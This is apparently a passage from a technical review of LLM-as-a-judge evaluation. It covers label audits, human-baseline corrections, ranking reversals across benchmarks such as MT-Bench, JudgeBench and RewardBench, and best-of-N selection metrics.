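The number of errors found also depends on how strict the reviewer is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 191 labels as wrong, but only 118 were marked wrong by at least two of three model reviewers, and only 38 by all three.

### Pooled ratings and the held-out rater

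Many benchmarks combine several people's ratings into one label, usually the average or median, which hides how much they disagreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three such benchmarks from software engineering. The first has 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, the second has 400 commit messages (short notes describing a change to the code) with six ratings each, and the third has 124 pieces of Java code that nine students rated for readability.

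The six raters often disagreed about how well a commit message described the change. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. On 45% of the messages, their scores were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

Researchers often compare the judge's agreement with the pooled label to people's agreement with one another. This favours the judge, because pooling removes much of the noise in individual ratings. Suppose quality varies between items with a variance of 1, and each rater adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Two raters' scores then have a correlation of

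1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50,

while one rater's correlation with the average of six others is

1 / √((1 + 1)(1 + 1/6)) ≈ 0.65.

A judge exactly as noisy as a person would therefore score 0.65 against the pooled label and appear to beat people, who score 0.50 against one another.

He and colleagues correct for this by comparing people with a pooled label too. They hold out one rater, take the median of the others, measure how well the held-out rater agrees with it, and repeat this for every rater. Using Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores, they calculate three gaps, each of which is positive when people do better than the judge:

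raw gap = α(people with one another) − α(judge with the median of all raters)

matched gap = α(held-out rater with the median of the others) − α(judge with the median of all raters)

pairwise gap = average α(person with person) − average α(person with judge).

These are results for the judges that the original studies had found to be best:

| Task and judge | Judge with pooled label | People with one another | Held-out rater | Matched gap |
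|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, accuracy and coverage of content (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 | +0.26 |
| Commit messages, what changed (GPT-4) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 | +0.24 |
| Commit messages, why it changed (GPT-4) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | +0.03 |
| Code readability (Mistral Large) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | +0.12 |

In the last two rows, the judge looks better than people in the raw comparison but worse in the comparison using a held-out rater. The readability gap could still be noise. The pairwise gaps, which involve no pooling, agree in direction, at +0.04 for why the code changed and +0.07 for readability.

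Newer models did not consistently outperform the original judges. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. The older judges had an advantage because He and colleagues reused the prompts from the original studies, which had picked the best-performing judge and prompt on the same data.

### A false advantage on disputed items

Judges can seem to do especially well on the items that people disagree on most. On the 23 Java summaries where all three people gave different scores for content, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45, while the held-out rater's was 0.02. The matched gap was −0.43, which appears to favor the judge by a wide margin.

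Most or all of that win may come from how the researchers chose the summaries. Suppose three people give a summary 1, 3 and 5. The pooled label is 3, so a judge that gives every summary a 3 matches it exactly. Each person, however, is compared with the median of the other two scores. That median is 4 for the person who gave 1 and 2 for the person who gave 5, so both are three points off. People look bad here because the researchers picked summaries on which those same people disagreed. They didn't use the judge's scores to pick them.

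To test this, He and colleagues held out one human rater, used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed, and scored the held-out rater as if they were the judge. That rater scored above the human baseline by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python ones. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4 Turbo's original lead is therefore no evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

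With six raters, the researchers could use three to select the disputed commit messages and the other three to provide the baseline. On the question of why the code changed, GPT-4's raw lead on disputed messages was 0.24. The lead fell to 0.06 against a held-out rater and to 0.03 with the separate groups of three.

He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), that gives disputed items less weight. For item i, let Hᵢ be the average distance between two people's ratings, Jᵢ the average distance between the judge and a person, and Rᵢ the average distance between a random score and a person. Then

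HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Jᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ), where wᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ − Hᵢ).

A score of 0 means that the judge is no closer to people than random scoring, and 1 means that it is as close as people are to one another. In their worked example, the random scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5:

| People's ratings | H | R | Weight | Judge's rating | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
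| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | – |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. The last item drops out because people's scores for it differed more than random scores would.

On commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for what changed and 0.87 for why. On readability, CodeVisionary, which combines the ratings of several AI agents, scored 1.13. The students disagreed so much about readability that the human and random references are close together, so small differences produce large changes in HCA. The 1.13 therefore doesn't mean that CodeVisionary judges readability better than people do.

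### BayesJudge

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, replace the single label with a probability for each verdict. Each pair has a preference θ, which is positive if A is better, and a tie parameter τ, which is higher if the responses are hard to separate. The probabilities of A, a tie and B are proportional to

e^θ, e^τ and e^(−θ).

The model also estimates how each person tends to mislabel, such as by calling ties too often, and each LLM judge's position bias, β. The judge behaves as if the preference were θ + β when A comes first and θ − β when B comes first. Its log-odds of choosing A over B are then 2θ + 2β and 2θ − 2β, respectively, so θ and β can both be estimated from its choices in the two orders.

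For example, suppose that a judge's odds of choosing A are 9 to 1 when A comes first and 1 to 1 when B comes first. The log odds are 2.20 and 0, which gives θ = β = 0.55. Without position bias, the odds would be e^(2 × 0.55), or 3 to 1 in favour of A.

BayesJudge has demanding data requirements:

- **Raters must be able to call a tie.** If 60% of people choose A when forced to pick, there may be no real ties, or half of the verdicts may be ties with the rest split 30 to 20.
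- **LLM judges must see both orders.** With only one order, a real preference for A looks the same as a preference for the first response.
- **Each rater must judge many items and behave consistently.** Otherwise the model can't learn that person's habits.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on pairs of news summaries with verdicts from three experts, five crowd workers and GPT-4o-mini. The model's uncertainty correlated with how much people disagreed (0.40), though some correlation is expected because the model uses people's votes.

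Adding the LLM's verdicts raised BayesJudge's accuracy at predicting a held-out expert's verdict from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered its accuracy at predicting a crowd worker's verdict from 68.9% to 42.3%. Anyone using BayesJudge therefore still has to decide whose opinion the benchmark should represent. BayesJudge also starts by assuming that raters are usually right, and the only LLM bias it models is position bias.

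### A short audit procedure

A researcher with limited time can check a benchmark's labels as follows:

1. **Write the rules first.** Decide what counts as a wrong label, and let reviewers mark more than one verdict as reasonable. When the instructions leave room for interpretation, forcing a single choice loses information, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out.
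2. **Choose two groups of items.** Take every item on which a judge contradicts the label, or a random sample if there are too many, and add a random sample of the items on which all judges match it. If 100 random items contain no wrong labels, the error rate in that group is probably below 3%.
3. **Have two people review each item independently.** Hide the labels and the judges' verdicts, and have a third person settle disagreements. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per item. A language model is a poor substitute for the second person. On disputed decisions about relevance in the citation benchmark of Leung and colleagues, individual models matched the human reviewer between 38% and 85% of the time.
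4. **Check the scoring program.** In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), people found about 30 faulty items among 100 questions from the maths test GSM8K. Nearly all of the faults were in the automatic grading, and only about one was a wrong answer key.
5. **Keep the two faults apart.** Correct the wrong labels, and report scores on the undecidable items separately.
6. **Estimate the overall error rate.** Scale up the random sample before adding the two groups together. If 2% of the 204 HaluEval answers that both judges got "right" had wrong labels, that would add about 4 errors to the 28 known ones, for a total of 13%. Both judges' corrected scores would also fall by about 1.7 points.
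7. **Publish the scores before and after the corrections,** along with each reviewer's individual verdicts. Reviewers make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust a judge's estimated error rates for them if the reviewers' own error rates are known.

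## How the choice of benchmarks changes which judge looks best

Two sound benchmarks with correct labels can still rank the same judges differently. Which judge scores highest on a suite can therefore depend on which benchmarks the suite includes and how it averages their scores.

### The Selene Mini ranking with and without FLASK

*Atla Selene Mini* tests judges on 11 benchmarks: three for absolute scoring, six for pairwise choice and two for classification. The pairwise benchmarks include EvalBiasBench, which tests whether a judge resists common biases such as a preference for long answers. The classification benchmarks include InfoBench, which tests whether a judge can tell if a response meets a particular requirement. For the overall score, Atla averages the scores within each task type, then averages the three results.

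Selene Mini came first with 0.756, and SFR-Judge-8B (also called SFR-LLaMA-3.1-8B-Judge) came second with 0.749. Removing FLASK, one of the absolute-scoring benchmarks, reverses them:

| | Selene Mini | SFR-Judge-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring, all three benchmarks | 0.6477 | 0.6067 |
| Absolute scoring, without FLASK | 0.6650 | 0.6500 |
| Pairwise choice | 0.7750 | 0.7865 |
| Classification | 0.8465 | 0.8540 |
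| **Overall** | **0.756** | **0.749** |
| **Overall, without FLASK** | **0.762** | **0.764** |

For example, Selene Mini's overall score without FLASK is

(0.6650 + 0.7750 + 0.8465) / 3 = 0.762.

Selene Mini's overall score is 0.007 higher than SFR-Judge-8B's, although SFR-Judge-8B did better on seven of the 11 benchmarks and led on both pairwise choice and classification. Selene Mini scored much higher on FLASK, 0.613 to 0.520. Each absolute-scoring benchmark counts for one ninth of the overall score, so this gap contributes 0.093 / 9 ≈ 0.010 to Selene Mini's overall lead, more than the full 0.007.

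Averaging by task type also gives each classification benchmark three times the weight of each pairwise one (one sixth compared with one eighteenth). This matters most for a judge with uneven scores. Prometheus-2-7B, which did badly on classification, scores 0.520 with Atla's method but 0.562 if all 11 benchmarks count equally.

Another problem is that the overall score mixes correlations with accuracies. A judge that guesses has a correlation of about 0 but an accuracy of about 50% on a two-way choice, so the same gap covers more of the range between guessing and a perfect score in accuracy than in correlation. If we rescale the accuracies so that guessing scores 0, Selene Mini's lead on the full suite shrinks to less than 0.002.

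The two judges are effectively tied. SFR-Judge-8B leads by 0.0013 when FLASK is excluded, but its correlations are available only to two decimal places, and rounding could change its score by up to 0.0017.

### Scores copied from another report

Atla copied SFR-Judge-8B's scores from *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, in which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the model and tested it on 13 benchmarks, including Atla's 11. The copied figures for FLASK and BiGGen Bench match the paper's correlations with human scores, not those with GPT-4's scores.

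Both teams also tested GPT-4o-mini, so we can check how well their results agree:

| Benchmark | Wang and colleagues | *Atla Selene Mini* |
|---|---|---|
| EvalBiasBench | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| HHH | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| InstruSum | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| LFQA | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| Auto-J | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| RewardBench | 80.1% | 80.1% |

The largest difference is ten points. Wang and colleagues ran every pairwise benchmark except RewardBench in both answer orders and reported the better result. That can only raise a score, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini did worse in their tests on EvalBiasBench and HHH. Different prompts or model versions are more likely causes.

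EvalBiasBench is also small. All of its published scores are consistent with a set of 80 pairs, so the ten-point difference is eight pairs, and Selene Mini's lead over SFR-Judge-8B on it is one pair. The differences partly cancel in the average, where GPT-4o-mini would score 0.740 with Wang and colleagues' figures and 0.743 with Atla's. Still, that 0.003 gap is nearly half of Selene Mini's overall lead over SFR-Judge-8B.

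The two benchmarks that Atla left out are PreferenceBench and FeedbackBench, both built by the team behind Prometheus. They put three of the judges in exactly the opposite order from RewardBench and MT-Bench:

| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench | PreferenceBench | FeedbackBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 0.81 | 78.6% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.1% | 0.72 | 89.6% | 0.84 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 72.0% | 0.46 | 95.2% | 0.88 |

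Prometheus-2-7B probably does well on the last two benchmarks because they resemble its training data. In a suite of only these two, this 7-billion-parameter model would rank above GPT-4o.

### Rank changes across MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench

A suite with many judges shows how common such reversals are. *Reliability without Validity* ranks its 21 judges by Cohen's kappa on each of three benchmarks. Eleven of them move by at least four places between their best and worst ranks. These are some of the ranks:

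| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 20 | 21 | 19 |

Llama 3.3 70B moves the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the table of ranks shows 15.)

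The Spearman correlation between two rankings without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a judge's two ranks and n is the number of judges. For MT-Bench and JudgeBench, the squared differences add up to 766, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 766) / (21 × 440) ≈ 0.50.

MT-Bench's correlation with RewardBench (0.51) is about the same as its correlation with JudgeBench, but the correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is much higher (0.89). So most of the disagreement is between MT-Bench and the other two.

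### Why MT-Bench gives a different order

This is partly because scores bunch together on MT-Bench, while the kappas on JudgeBench cover a range more than four times as wide. Among the eleven judges in 7th to 17th place on MT-Bench, whose scores are close together, the rank correlation with JudgeBench is negative (−0.37), but with so few judges this is consistent with no relationship.

We can roughly estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. The MT-Bench kappas have a standard deviation of 0.034 across judges, and each has a sampling error of about 0.015, so noise accounts for about (0.015 / 0.034)², or a fifth, of their variance. On JudgeBench it accounts for about 5%. Even if both benchmarks measured exactly the same ability, noise would limit the expected correlation between them to about

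√(0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.87.

The correlation between the kappas, rather than their ranks, is 0.66. With 21 judges, the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 0.85. Noise therefore explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

The benchmarks also measure different things: MT-Bench measures agreement with human preferences, and JudgeBench measures correctness. Llama 3.3 70B matched people slightly more often than MiniMax M2.7 on MT-Bench (84.1% compared with 82.8%, excluding human ties), but on JudgeBench Llama scored 66.4% and MiniMax scored 86.8%. A developer who compared them only on MT-Bench would miss that 20-point gap. RewardBench may agree better with JudgeBench because nearly half of RewardBench's pairs are about maths or code.

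The treatment of ties also affects a judge's rank. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 13th on MT-Bench by kappa, which almost certainly includes the pairs that people called ties, but 6th by exact match, which leaves them out. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 leads by kappa and Gemini 3.1 Pro by exact match.

Finally, the order can depend on who supplied the labels. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o correlated better than SFR-Judge-70B with FLASK's human scores (0.69 vs. 0.66) but slightly worse with its GPT-4 scores (0.73 vs. 0.74). Correcting faulty labels can also reverse the order of two judges, as it did for Jev and GPT-6 on HaluEval. These reversals involve small gaps, though, and differences in labels alone are unlikely to move a judge 15 places.

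### Verdicts a judge can read and verdicts it must derive

Li and colleagues explain most clearly why one judge can match another on some benchmarks and score far lower on others. They pooled 9,350 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench, HaluEval and RM-Bench, grouped them by skill, and compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 at a low reasoning setting.

| Skill | Jev's accuracy minus GPT-6's, in points |
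|---|---|
| Judging chat quality | +2.2 |
| Preferring refusals of harmful requests | +2.0 |
| Preferring answers to harmless requests | −1.6 |
| Checking an answer against evidence | −1.1 |
| Expert knowledge | −7.0 |
| Code | −12.9 |
| Maths | −14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | −27.6 |

In the first four rows, the judge can reach a verdict directly from the text. For instance, it only has to compare an answer with its evidence to see whether they contradict each other. In the last four rows, it has to derive or check a result. Jev's small leads in the table are all within sampling error.

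The gap between the judges also varies between test sets for the same skill. Jev and GPT-6 both scored 99% to 100% on RewardBench's code pairs, where the bug is visible in the program. Jev trailed by 21.4 points on JudgeBench's coding pairs, which require the judge to trace what the program does. On LLMBar, Jev matched GPT-6 on the natural pairs but trailed by 18.2 points on adversarial pairs whose wrong answer follows a similar instruction instead of the one given.

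Difficulty could explain some of this. If both judges score almost 100%, no gap can appear, whatever skill the items require. Li and colleagues measured difficulty by counting how many of 13 other LLM judges got each item wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, Jev scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. On the 311 that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%, but many of those items have questionable labels. Jev fell behind only on items of intermediate difficulty, for example by 15.3 points on those that six to nine judges got wrong.

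Difficulty doesn't fully explain Jev's gap, however. On items that six to nine judges got wrong, the gap was 42.2 points on JudgeBench, much larger than the average across the three benchmarks. That fits the idea that deriving an answer is harder for Jev than other kinds of difficult judgment. The researchers made these comparisons after collecting the main results, so the distinction between reading and deriving is more an explanation of the data than a tested prediction.

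It does help to explain why the leading judge changes from one benchmark to the next:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 94.0% | 71.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 92.8% | 74.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% |
| Jev | 92.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% |

Skywork's reward model came second of 17 judges on RewardBench but tied for 13th on JudgeBench. Qwen3.8 27B was slightly ahead of GPT-6 on RewardBench but almost 19 points behind it on JudgeBench.

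Pooling these results hides much of the gap. Of the 4,850 judgments in the three benchmarks, 3,000 are from HaluEval and only 350 from JudgeBench, so JudgeBench counts for 7% of the pooled score. On that score, Jev trails GPT-6 by 1.7 points. If each benchmark counts equally, the gap triples:

(0 + 14.5 + 1.1) / 3 = 5.2 points.

Jev moves only from eighth to seventh among the 15 language-model judges. A ranking can therefore stay nearly the same while the differences that matter to a user grow or shrink.

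### More datasets and no single winner

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared judges on a much wider range of tasks. Its collection, JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench), has 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. The tasks include rating translations, recipes and dialogue, and spotting ungrammatical sentences or toxic messages. The team tested 11 language models, all now old, and mostly gave each model the same instructions the human raters had received.

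GPT-4o had the highest average kappa for labels, tied with Llama 3.1 70B, and the highest average Spearman correlation for scores. But among the six models that most reliably gave valid answers, GPT-4o ranked first without a tie in only 15 of the 32 sets of results. Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o did best at judging acceptability and wordiness, while two Mixtral models did best at judging coherence and consistency.

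The scores behind these averages also vary widely. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on LLMBar's natural pairs and −0.24 on one set of safety ratings, where it agreed with people less than chance would predict. Some of the low safety scores result from the scoring method, because models often refused to judge sensitive material and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid answer with a random one.

The best judge can differ even between two datasets for the same task. When GPT-4o rated English-to-German translations from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings. On the 2023 data the correlation was 0.22, possibly because the newer translations were closer in quality. GPT-4o had the highest correlation of the six models on the 2020 set, while Mixtral 8x22B was narrowly ahead on the 2023 set.

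The judges in JUDGE-BENCH agreed with people more on human-written text than on model-written text, the opposite of the result in RealMath-Eval. The difference may come from the tasks. RealMath-Eval used human and model answers to the same maths problems, but in JUDGE-BENCH the human and model texts come from different datasets and the judges assess different qualities. JUDGE-BENCH is therefore weak evidence about how agreement depends on who wrote the text.

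A newer comparison also found no overall winner. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judges on LLMBar, on votes from Chatbot Arena, on PandaLM's set of human preferences and on a small set of graded technical answers called Judge's Verdict. They also checked whether a larger model from the same family, Qwen3, was a better judge:

| Dataset | Items | Best judge | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
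|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | GLM-5.1, 90.0% | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | MiMo-V2-Pro, 74.2% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | 894 | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | GLM-5.1, 68.0% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Making Qwen3 about 19 times larger raised its score by 21 points on LLMBar and 6 on Chatbot Arena. The larger model scored slightly lower on the other two benchmarks, although both drops could be noise. On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 and people reached 0.92, so a ceiling doesn't explain the lack of improvement there. A researcher who tested only on PandaLM might conclude that model size doesn't affect how well a model judges.

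Yang and colleagues found just as little change between successive releases of MiniMax's models. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the nine comparisons, even before correcting for multiple tests.

### Fine-tuned judges outside their own format

Models trained specifically to judge can have especially uneven results across benchmarks, because their developers often test them on data similar to their training data. *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained on pairwise choice, Prometheus on absolute scoring, and Auto-J on both.

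| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 79.0% | 68.2% | 0.65 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.2% | 72.3% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 85.3% | 74.1% | 0.74 |

The last column gives Pearson correlations. Prometheus beat GPT-4 at absolute scoring but came last on both sets of pairs. Even those pairwise results depended on a workaround, in which Prometheus scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. When it chose between the answers directly, it got only 24.6% on JudgeLM's pairs. JudgeLM also needed a workaround on Prometheus's data, where its correlation fell to 0.40 unless the reference answer was presented as the other response in a pair.

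A judge that generalises well can still score lower in one column than in another. JudgeLM scored about 11 points lower on PandaLM's pairs than on its own, but so did GPT-4, which suggests that PandaLM's pairs were harder or had noisier labels. The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because GPT-4 also supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test set. Even so, JudgeLM seems to have done fairly well on new pairs and much worse on a new format.

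Huang and colleagues also found signs that the judges' instructions had little effect on their judgments. Auto-J was no better at detecting hallucinations in HaluEval with a prompt specifically about hallucinations than with its usual general prompt. Its accuracy on HaluEval's questions was 58.3% with the specific prompt and 59.6% with the general one.

Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, a later judge, shows a similar weakness. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it averaged 76.7% on pairwise benchmarks, almost the same as GPT-4o's 76.8%, but its average correlation on absolute scoring was 0.27, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. Except for classification, Wang and colleagues tested each judge only on formats it had been trained for, so a judge may do poorly on a format even after some training on it.

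Broader training can solve much of this problem. Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge on 680,000 examples covering absolute scoring, pairwise choice and classification. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.68 on absolute scoring, 80.9% on pairwise choice and 85.4% on classification. It was slightly behind GPT-4o-mini on absolute scoring, where GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.71, but its performance did not collapse as that of Prometheus and OffsetBias did.

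However, training on every format doesn't guarantee good results on new material. SFR-Judge-70B averaged 84.3% on Wang and colleagues' pairwise benchmarks, but Xu and colleagues report 51.4% on ContextualJudgeBench, where the answers are based on a supplied source. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, because ContextualJudgeBench requires the right choice in both answer orders, while Wang and colleagues use the score from the better order. SFR-Judge-70B was also less than four points behind o1, the best judge on ContextualJudgeBench.

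*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* keeps the format and type of question fixed and changes only which models wrote the answers. The researchers trained judges on pairs of answers to maths problems, written by older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. Every judge did worse on pairs written by newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

Retraining the judges on the newer answers improved their scores on those answers, so part of the drop came from having trained on older models' answers. Part may also have come from stronger models' answers being harder to judge. Judges trained on newer answers handled old ones better than judges trained on older answers handled new ones. A fine-tuned judge can therefore rank lower when a benchmark switches to more recent answers, even if the questions stay the same.

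### Judges that stay near the top

The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly stable across benchmarks, though. *Reliability without Validity* names Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the two judges that stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks, although its table puts Opus fourth on RewardBench, 0.001 behind third place. Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini ranked 17th or lower on every benchmark.

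The 21 judges form 210 pairs, and in 127 of these (60%), the same judge ranks higher on all three benchmarks. If the rankings were unrelated, that would happen in about a quarter of pairs. So most large differences in ability show up whichever benchmark a researcher picks, but the order of judges in the middle depends much more on the benchmark.

Claude Opus 5.5 also outperformed GPT-5.6 in all of Subramanian's tests with reasoning, but some of its leads were small, and those benchmarks mainly test correctness.

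A judge whose rank is stable in one study may still rank differently in another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench by 96.4% to 81.2%, with GPT-5.4's reasoning turned off and Gemini given a small reasoning budget. Li and colleagues ran both models on the same 350 pairs with low reasoning effort and no written explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% and Gemini 87.4%. Gemini ranked sixth on JudgeBench in that study, although it ranked first on RewardBench.

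## Choosing benchmarks that match the judge's job

A benchmark is most informative when it tests the judge on the job it will do in use. A judge may have to pick the best of several answers, rank whole systems or check single replies for mistakes. A good score on one of these jobs is weak evidence of how well the judge will do the others.

### Picking the best of several answers

A high overall correlation is weak evidence that a judge will do well at best-of-N selection, and it can even favour the wrong judge. Suppose two judges score three answers to an easy prompt and three to a hard one:

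| Prompt | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 90 | 80 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 90 | 60 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 90 | 40 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 40 | 40 |

Judge A's scores have a correlation of 0.93 with true quality, and judge B's have a correlation of 0.38. But judge A can't tell the answers to either prompt apart, so its picks are random and have an average quality of 0.6. Judge B always picks the best answer, so its picks have an average quality of 0.7.

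Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over random choice the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

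The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21.0%. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation therefore splits into

0.47 ≈ √(0.74 × 0.81) × 0.53 + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.41 + 0.06,

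where 0.53 is the correlation between the prompt averages, worked out from the other figures. Only 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from telling answers to the same prompt apart.

Ties also made the choice harder, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs. The answers were also similar, since all four came from Llama models. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four. A benchmark with many obviously bad answers can therefore make a judge look much more useful than it will be.

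The 21.0% figure may be a little too low. The study takes its reference scores as given from an earlier dataset, and if those scores are noisy, some of the "best" answers scored highest only by luck, so no judge could have identified them. Overall correlation was still a reasonable guide to which judge was better, though not to how much any of them would help. On a sample of 500 prompts, it ranked five judges in the same order as recovery did, from Llama 3.3 70B (correlation 0.31, recovery 18.6%) to GPT-5.2 (correlation 0.87, recovery 69.4%).

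Asking for a direct choice can reduce ties. On 7,000 pairs, it raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when judges compared all six pairs among four answers, GPT-5's recovery was lower with direct choices (68.6%) than with scores (79.8%). This test is weak evidence because it had only 40 prompts and its 79.8% is far above GPT-5's 21.0% in the main study. A developer should test both methods with the number of answers the system will generate.

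### Comparing the judge with a cheaper method

Random choice is often too easy a baseline. A developer who doesn't use a judge will usually take the model's greedy answer, which the model writes by choosing the most likely token at every step. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, use that answer as the baseline in their benchmark, JETTS. For each problem in maths, code or instruction following, the judge picks from ten answers by the same model: the greedy one and nine random samples. Its score is

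h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_best − p_greedy),

where p is the average performance of the chosen answers. If greedy answers solve 60% of problems, and at least one of the ten answers is right on 80%, a judge with h = 0.177 would raise the success rate to about 63.5%.

| Judge | h |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
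| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| Greedy answer | 0 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

The two Skywork judges are only about four points apart on RewardBench, but the larger one helped more than four times as much here. Prometheus-2 7B beat random choice but still made the results worse than using no judge. Most judges also had negative scores on code. In maths, no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer.

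JETTS is also one of the few benchmarks to test critiques. The model that wrote the answer revised it up to nine times using the judge's comments, and the judge then picked the best version. For all six judges that could write critiques, the picked version was worse on average than the better of two simpler baselines, keeping the greedy answer or picking from ten separate answers. The judges often praised clear but wrong answers in their critiques. All of these judges are small or medium-sized models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges, but the baselines are still worth copying.

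### Ranking several answers to one instruction

Some training methods use the ranking of all the responses, not only the best one. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has 842 instructions with about seven responses each. The responses to each instruction all come from the same model. Each instruction has a checklist of requirements, and people marked whether each response met them. One response ranks above another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more, so nobody has to decide whether a missed word limit is worse than a wrong format.

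The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Kendall correlation of 0.609 with the reference order when it checked each requirement separately. People who had not worked on the labels reached 0.755. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.395 with the same method but 0.288 when it compared whole responses. No specialised reward model exceeded 0.2.

The judges were much worse at spotting broken requirements than at confirming met ones:

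| Judge | F1, requirement met | F1, requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 |

The scores in the first column overstate the judges' ability because the responses met 74.6% of the requirements. A judge that marked every requirement as met would have an F1 of about 0.85 there, the same as Qwen3-32B. The second column is more useful for choosing a judge to catch errors.

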